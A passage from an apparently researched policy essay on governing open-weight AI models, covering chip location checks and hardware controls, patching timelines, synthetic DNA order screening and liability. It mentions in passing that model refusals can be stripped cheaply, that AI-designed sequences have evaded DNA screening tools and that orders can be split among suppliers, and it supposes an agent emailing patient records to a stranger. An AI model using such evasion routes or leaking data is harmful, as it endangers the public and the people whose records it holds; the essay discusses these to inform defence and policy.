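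Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The checks also require trusted servers near the chips.

Nvidia already has software that estimates where its chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers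 to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). But Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool also depends on the operator's cooperation, and an operator that sells its chips to a smuggler can report a broken server or stop responding. Investigators would then know where to look, but the chips would keep working.

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check, but not necessarily a signal from the chip. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". It could choose between options that include location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that inspections need to be random or at short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. Otherwise, an operator could prepare for a visit.

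Company attestations are another option, but they would be only the operator's own word. The location signals would be much harder to fake, but the industry has questioned whether they are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about this. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, at least for location checks that operators don't try to defeat.

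### Can a chip enforce rules about AI?

The United States can use location checks to learn that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is running a hospital's software or being used to plan a cyberattack. Several other mechanisms could report or limit what a chip is used for.

| Mechanism | What it could do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Prove which program is running while keeping its data secret | Available, but mostly on general-purpose processors |
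| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove a claim about a computation without revealing the model | Research |
| Operating licences | Slow down or stop a chip unless its owner renews a licence | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Enforce updatable rules inside a sealed AI chip | Proposal, mainly for new chips |

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area inside the processor. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement about it, called an attestation, which an outsider can check. This works for small models, but in tests that Gomes cites, ordinary AI chips ran DeepSeek models 12 times faster on average than general-purpose processors, and traffic between the two kinds of chip was not yet encrypted. Nvidia is extending confidential computing to its AI chips.

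Operating licences work more like a subscription. The chip checks a signed licence against its own clock, so it can work offline, and it slows down or stops when the licence expires. A smuggled chip would therefore become useless after a few months, which a location check can't achieve. An inspector could deliver a new licence by hand to a military site with no internet connection.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a second processor to an AI chip and seal both inside a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor would apply rules to the chip's work. For example, a group of chips could prove that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model or its data. Several governments could jointly control the rules. The designers want the system to withstand even a hostile state, but accept that early versions may have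 to trade some security for more sophisticated rules.

These mechanisms raise objections that apply less strongly to location checks, most obviously surveillance. A record of what every chip runs would expose trade secrets and private research, and a government could use it against people other than criminals. FlexHEG's abstract proofs address this well in principle because they reveal only whether the owner followed a rule, but the owner would still have to trust that the second processor does nothing else. Publishing the design would help, although few buyers could confirm that their chip matched it.

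A mechanism that can switch off chips is also a security risk. Anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the licence system might be able to shut down thousands of servers at once, including those in hospitals. A location check is safer in this respect because it only reports where a chip is, so a mistake leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown.

Another objection is that hardware controls could reduce chipmakers' foreign sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A compulsory American control inside every chip would make such suspicions much harder to answer. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in a recent quarter, but foreign buyers outside China matter more to it, and they might also prefer a chip that no other government can disable. Supporters reply that manufacturers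 could sell more chips if verified chips let Washington approve exports that it would otherwise refuse. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where Washington worries that chips will be diverted to others, but less so for China, where it objects to the buyer.

### Governing open weights through hardware

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that governments should stop trying to restrict open weights and put safeguards in the hardware that runs them. He reasons that restrictions push people towards foreign suppliers, smuggled chips and private use that nobody can monitor, and that they hurt countries that can't train their own models. In a 2024 study he cites, only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered AI chips. For the other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to avoid depending on a foreign service.

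The claim about dependence is convincing, and it fits what happened in June 2026, when foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The evidence that restrictions lead people to use AI secretly is weaker. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the survey asked about public tools, many of which are hosted services. It shows that people ignore office rules, but it is little evidence of how attackers would respond to limits on weights.

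Gomes proposes starting with three rules. Chips would record any training run above a certain size in a signed log. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on approved hardware. Chips would have to check in regularly and would lose some of their abilities if they didn't. He says these rules wouldn't restrict what people train or how they deploy it.

That description fits the training log, which is the most practical of the three. Large runs already need thousands of chips, so a log would affect few companies, and governments could learn of a new model months before its developer had it ready to publish. The log wouldn't cover people who remove safeguards, because no useful reporting threshold could be low enough to include them. Gomes himself stresses that removing safeguards takes a negligible amount of computing power, and the attack on filtered models described earlier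 would cost about $50.

The rule about approved copies does restrict deployment, but it conflicts with publishing weights. It can work if the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can read them, but then outsiders can't freely copy or modify the model, and it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. If the developer publishes ordinary weights, anyone can load them onto a chip without the mechanism. The technology is also far from ready. One prototype that Gomes cites can move a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but only with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. K3's weights are almost 90 million times larger.

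Chips could instead run only models that have an approved signature. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records would need a new signature, as would a criminal who removed its refusals. Someone would have to test every modified version, and Hugging Face already hosts more than two million models. Gomes also suggests limiting how much computing power people can use without attestation. The limit would have to be below 24 chips to affect someone running K3 on H100s. A limit that low would also cover many laboratories and small businesses, and it would still not affect the model on the gaming card.

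Older chips are a further problem. Gomes compares the transition to the phasing out of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, when governments set rules for new production and waited for old equipment to wear out. The comparison is fair for training, because a frontier developer needs the newest chips and soon replaces them, but it works badly for running models, because better small models keep making old chips more useful. An H100 bought in 2024 can therefore do more dangerous work in 2027 than when it was new.

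Gomes acknowledges that adoption may be the hardest part. Nvidia and TSMC could bring the mechanism to most of the world's AI chips, but China's chipmakers would have to include it too. Otherwise anyone who disliked the rules could buy Chinese chips, and restrictions on chips would create the same pressure that he expects from restrictions on weights. He proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with regional authorities in Africa, Southeast Asia and South America to check compliance. Without a say over the rules, countries that adopted open models to escape foreign control would run them on chips that a foreign authority could slow down.

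## Can the points where harm would occur be guarded instead?

Chip controls and limits on hosts or agent frameworks can't reach a model that runs on a gaming card. But to do damage, whoever runs that model still has to go through something else, such as a server with an unfixed flaw, a company that makes DNA, a bank or a social media platform. Defenders can strengthen these points without knowing who has which model.

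Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this "adaptation", meaning anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They expect controls on models to become less practical as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps to individuals.

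In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends preparing for a new capability's spread during its "adaptation buffer", the time before it becomes widely available. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends making resilience the main approach to catastrophic AI risks.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. The phishing column below is their example, and the other column applies the same steps to biology.

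| Type of measure | Purpose | Phishing for an arms maker's secrets | A virus built from synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or riskier | Hide staff contact details | Check DNA orders and customers |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff and limit who can open secret files | Protect people with masks or existing vaccines |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Plant false documents among the real ones | Expand hospital care and develop new vaccines |

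The scheme helps people think of measures, but it doesn't show that any of them work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested.

Banks are among the best placed to use all three. A thief who clones a manager's voice to order a payment still needs an account to receive it. A bank can check who opens accounts, delay large first payments to a new recipient, and freeze the money if the customer complains in time. Fraud is common and a bank can survive most of it, so it can learn from its losses. Platforms can also ask for proof that a person runs an account. If election manipulation succeeds anyway, a government can investigate or, in extreme cases, rerun the vote.

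### From a software flaw to an installed fix

Several parties have to act on a software flaw before it stops being dangerous. In this example, a defender finds the flaw with a new closed model, and the repair is assumed to take 30 days.

1. On day 0, the defender reports the flaw to the people who maintain the software.
2. Over the next 30 days, they confirm it, write a fix and test that the fix breaks nothing else.
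3. On day 30, they publish the fix. Attackers can now study it to learn where the flaw was.
4. Each organisation finds its affected machines, tests the update and installs it. At the typical pace, it finishes around day 73.

The 43 days for the last step is the median time to patch a vulnerability fully in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking after about five months, or around day 150. The typical organisation would therefore finish patching about 11 weeks before an open model could find the flaw as easily as the closed one did.

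That margin is misleading because an attacker can turn a published fix into an attack, which is easier than finding the flaw independently. The open model GLM-5.3 did this for Firefox in as little as 12 hours. The organisation is exposed to such an attacker from about day 31 to day 73, however far open models are behind.

Many organisations also never finish their repairs. Verizon looked at flaws that attackers were known to be using, from a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. More than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs.

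The number of flaws is part of the problem. The median organisation had 11 of CISA's listed flaws to fix in the earlier year, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase at roughly 50%. Combining these figures with the shares that organisations fixed gives a rough count:

- Earlier year: 11 × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 flaws fully fixed
- 2025: 16.5 × 0.26 ≈ 4.3 flaws fully fixed

This mixes a median with an overall percentage, so it is only a rough indication that organisations completed about as many repairs as before while the list grew. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that they did more patching work in 2025. Both can be true, since a company that updates 90 of its 100 affected machines has done a lot of patching but has not completed the repair.

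All this happened before the biggest advances in AI hacking. Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, months before Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities had already overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

### What AI can speed up in cyber defence

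Software defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they also have the source code, can test it openly and can start before the software is released. A model can also write a fix, check it and help an organisation find its affected machines. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with widely available ones.

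Finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to repair them. CIS blames a backlog of reports for the closure of bug programmes at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and at HackerOne. Even if maintainers produce the extra fixes, attackers can learn from each published fix where to look on machines that haven't installed it. Extra effort is therefore most useful late in the process, on automatic updates, spare systems that let a hospital restart a server safely, and replacements for equipment that no longer gets fixes.

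Some attacks will still succeed, so operators also need ways to limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

### How companies screen DNA orders

A virus is a short piece of genetic code in a protein shell, and its sequence is often freely available online. Researchers can order synthetic DNA and use it to rebuild a virus without a natural sample. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the first team to rebuild poliovirus this way, in 2002, spent $300,000, and equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. IFP examined more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders.

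Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen both the order and the customer. Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity, employer and publications, and whether they appear on sanctions lists. If the sequence is worrying, a specialist considers whether the customer has a legitimate need for it, as a vaccine laboratory might. The supplier then ships the order, asks for more information, or refuses and reports it.

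Checking the sequence is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking the customer costs more because people do much of the work, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. Even a small cost matters to a supplier whose competitors don't screen, and the supplier is paying for screening that helps protect everyone from a pandemic.

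### Which suppliers have to screen?

As of November 2026, no American law required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The White House issued a national policy on 5 November, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it applies only to people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. These recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory) from certified suppliers.

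To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

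This improves on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' own word. But a privately funded buyer can still use an uncertified supplier, and a later administration can change the policy. Biosecurity experts raised other problems in a *Science* article summarised by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would get enough money.

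Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty beyond federal grantees. A public letter in June asked Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA.

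Other governments were also still preparing rules in mid-2026. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, New Zealand had introduced legislation, and the UK had named mandatory screening as a priority. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may affect foreign suppliers first, because companies want access to the American market. IFP's essay describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American grants.

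### How much do voluntary checks cover?

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. NTI estimates that they have 80% of the world market, which would leave about 20% of orders unscreened, a figure that ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) also cites. But the 80% estimate was already in use when the consortium had only 11 members, so it may be out of date.

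Measuring coverage by market share also overstates protection, because an attacker can choose a small supplier as easily as a large one. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. If 20 large companies made 80% of sales and all of them screened orders, the other 180 could still be selling without screening. IFP therefore wants 80% of companies to screen by 2030, with 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

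A simple calculation shows why both numbers matter. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance that the supplier flags the order is

share of suppliers that screen × share of dangerous orders they recognise

With IFP's targets, the chance of blocking an attempt is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. It falls to 18% if only 20% of suppliers screen orders. If a refusal had no further consequences, an attacker facing the 72% system could keep trying and would need fewer than four attempts on average to succeed. Suppliers therefore need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them, so that someone investigates before the next attempt.

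The calculation fails if attackers know which suppliers don't screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do, because this would show attackers whom to avoid. Yet according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the November policy creates such a list, since grant recipients need to know which suppliers they may use. Unlisted suppliers might still screen, but attackers would know to try them first. A law covering every American supplier would largely remove this problem within the United States.

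IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is helpful but optimistic, because a professional thief steals many cars and risks being caught each time, while a terrorist may need only one successful set of orders and may care less about prison.

### What tests of screening have found

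Tests suggest that many suppliers would fail to catch a determined buyer. A 2025 study indicated that many shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies, conducted with industry and government, support the general conclusion. IFP's own team had a short fragment of the Ebola genome, not a whole virus, delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. The delivery shows that nobody checked whether the customer had a laboratory.

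AI can also make the sequences harder to recognise. According to ACHS (2026), Microsoft researchers showed that AI-generated sequences could get past suppliers' screening tools by looking harmless while keeping the structure of a harmful protein. Developers then updated the tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists of known agents will miss future designs that match nothing on the lists. Screeners will have to predict what a sequence does, which is harder than matching it to a list.

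New techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces also weaken screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) conclude that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They now want to add checks on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and sales of live pathogens, and they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. All three work for the non-profit Sentinel Bio, whose team also published the IFP essay. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* suggests a central system to spot orders split among suppliers, but doubts that such improvements will arrive before high-risk AI models become widely available.

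No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so supporters of screening can't measure how many attacks it prevents. A British analysis cited by IFP found a return of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, but that result must depend on an estimate of how likely such an attack is.

### Why biological defence takes longer

AI can improve the software that screens DNA, much as it helps programmers repair code. But if screening fails, the remaining defences are mostly physical goods that people have to manufacture and deliver, such as masks and vaccines. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

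The UK law firm Mishcon de Reya advises organisations to assume that attackers have the same AI tools and to build systems that stay secure anyway, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know their algorithms (*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). This is good advice for software, which programmers can redesign, but nobody can redesign the human immune system in five months. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation is especially difficult when harm is fast and irreversible.

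A few months' delay in publishing a dangerous biological capability could give suppliers time to update their screening, but it would rarely be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Who is responsible for an open model?

A government can also regulate what people do with AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, has special rules for AI that employers use in hiring, whichever model it runs on. Liability instead makes someone pay after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying may make them more careful beforehand.

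Open weights complicate both approaches by dividing the work among separate parties. A developer might publish a model, a hobbyist might remove its refusals and upload the result, and a software company might build that version into a booking agent. A clinic might then install the agent and give it access to patient records. If the agent emails the records to a stranger, the software company and the clinic are the obvious parties to examine, because they decided what the agent could read, whether it could send email and whether a person had to approve.

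dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, generalises this answer. The model's developer should answer for testing and the decision to release, the download site for accurate information about files, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to drink-driving, for which governments set standards for cars, license drivers and can punish bars that serve visibly drunk customers.

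The answer is less clear if a criminal uses the hobbyist's version to break into the clinic. The criminal is responsible but may be abroad, unknown or penniless. The clinic could try to sue the original developer for negligence, but Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent for holding a developer liable for a large attack that its open model enabled. Courts generally ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether reasonable care would have prevented it. The claim is harder to win when another person's deliberate crime caused the harm. The clinic would also have to prove which model the criminal used.

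A developer that had tested its model without safeguards and found strong hacking skills could hardly claim that an attack using those skills was unforeseeable. Liability alone could discourage testing, because the results might become evidence against the developer. A legal duty to test would remove the incentive to avoid it.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, settles some simpler cases. It treats software as a product, and injured people have to prove that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. A court might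 still have to decide whether a company like Moonshot acts commercially when it gives away weights and sells access to the same model.

### Should deployers carry the duties?

Deployers, the organisations that use a model, usually know the most about what could go wrong. A hospital knows which decisions could injure a patient, while a developer in Beijing may not know that the hospital uses its model. The hospital is also subject to local courts, and a duty to check its system applies equally to open and closed models. Researchers and small developers could keep publishing weights without having to predict every use.

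Criminals will ignore a rule against using AI to make a weapon, which mostly adds a charge to something that is already a crime. Duties on the businesses a criminal needs are harder to get around, because an attacker can't make a DNA supplier ship an order or a bank release a payment. These duties need to cover nearly all such businesses, which the American DNA policy doesn't.

Compensation also fails when the damage is too large. If a company worth $2 billion contributes to an attack that costs $500 billion, the victims can recover at most 0.4% of their losses from it, and money can't undo deaths. The threat of a lawsuit deters too little, because the company can't lose more than $2 billion, however large the harm. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but insurers can't cover a pandemic either. Catastrophic risks therefore need duties that apply before any harm occurs.

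Rules on use can also burden far more firms than rules on models. In a hypothetical case, ten developers spending $5 million each on tests would spend $50 million in total, while 50,000 deployers spending $10,000 each on compliance would spend $500 million. Many of those deployers would be clinics and shops with no AI specialists. Use rules should therefore concentrate on dangerous uses and on the few suppliers that many others depend on, so that a clinic doesn't need to repeat a virology test that the developer could do once.

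In his essay, the Drupal founder would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He says he firmly supports open weights, and in July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard. His test is reasonable for hacking, where governments can learn from smaller attacks before a catastrophic one. But in biology, the first clear evidence from outside a laboratory could be an outbreak, so a government would have to act on tests with harmless substitutes or accept that it might act too late.
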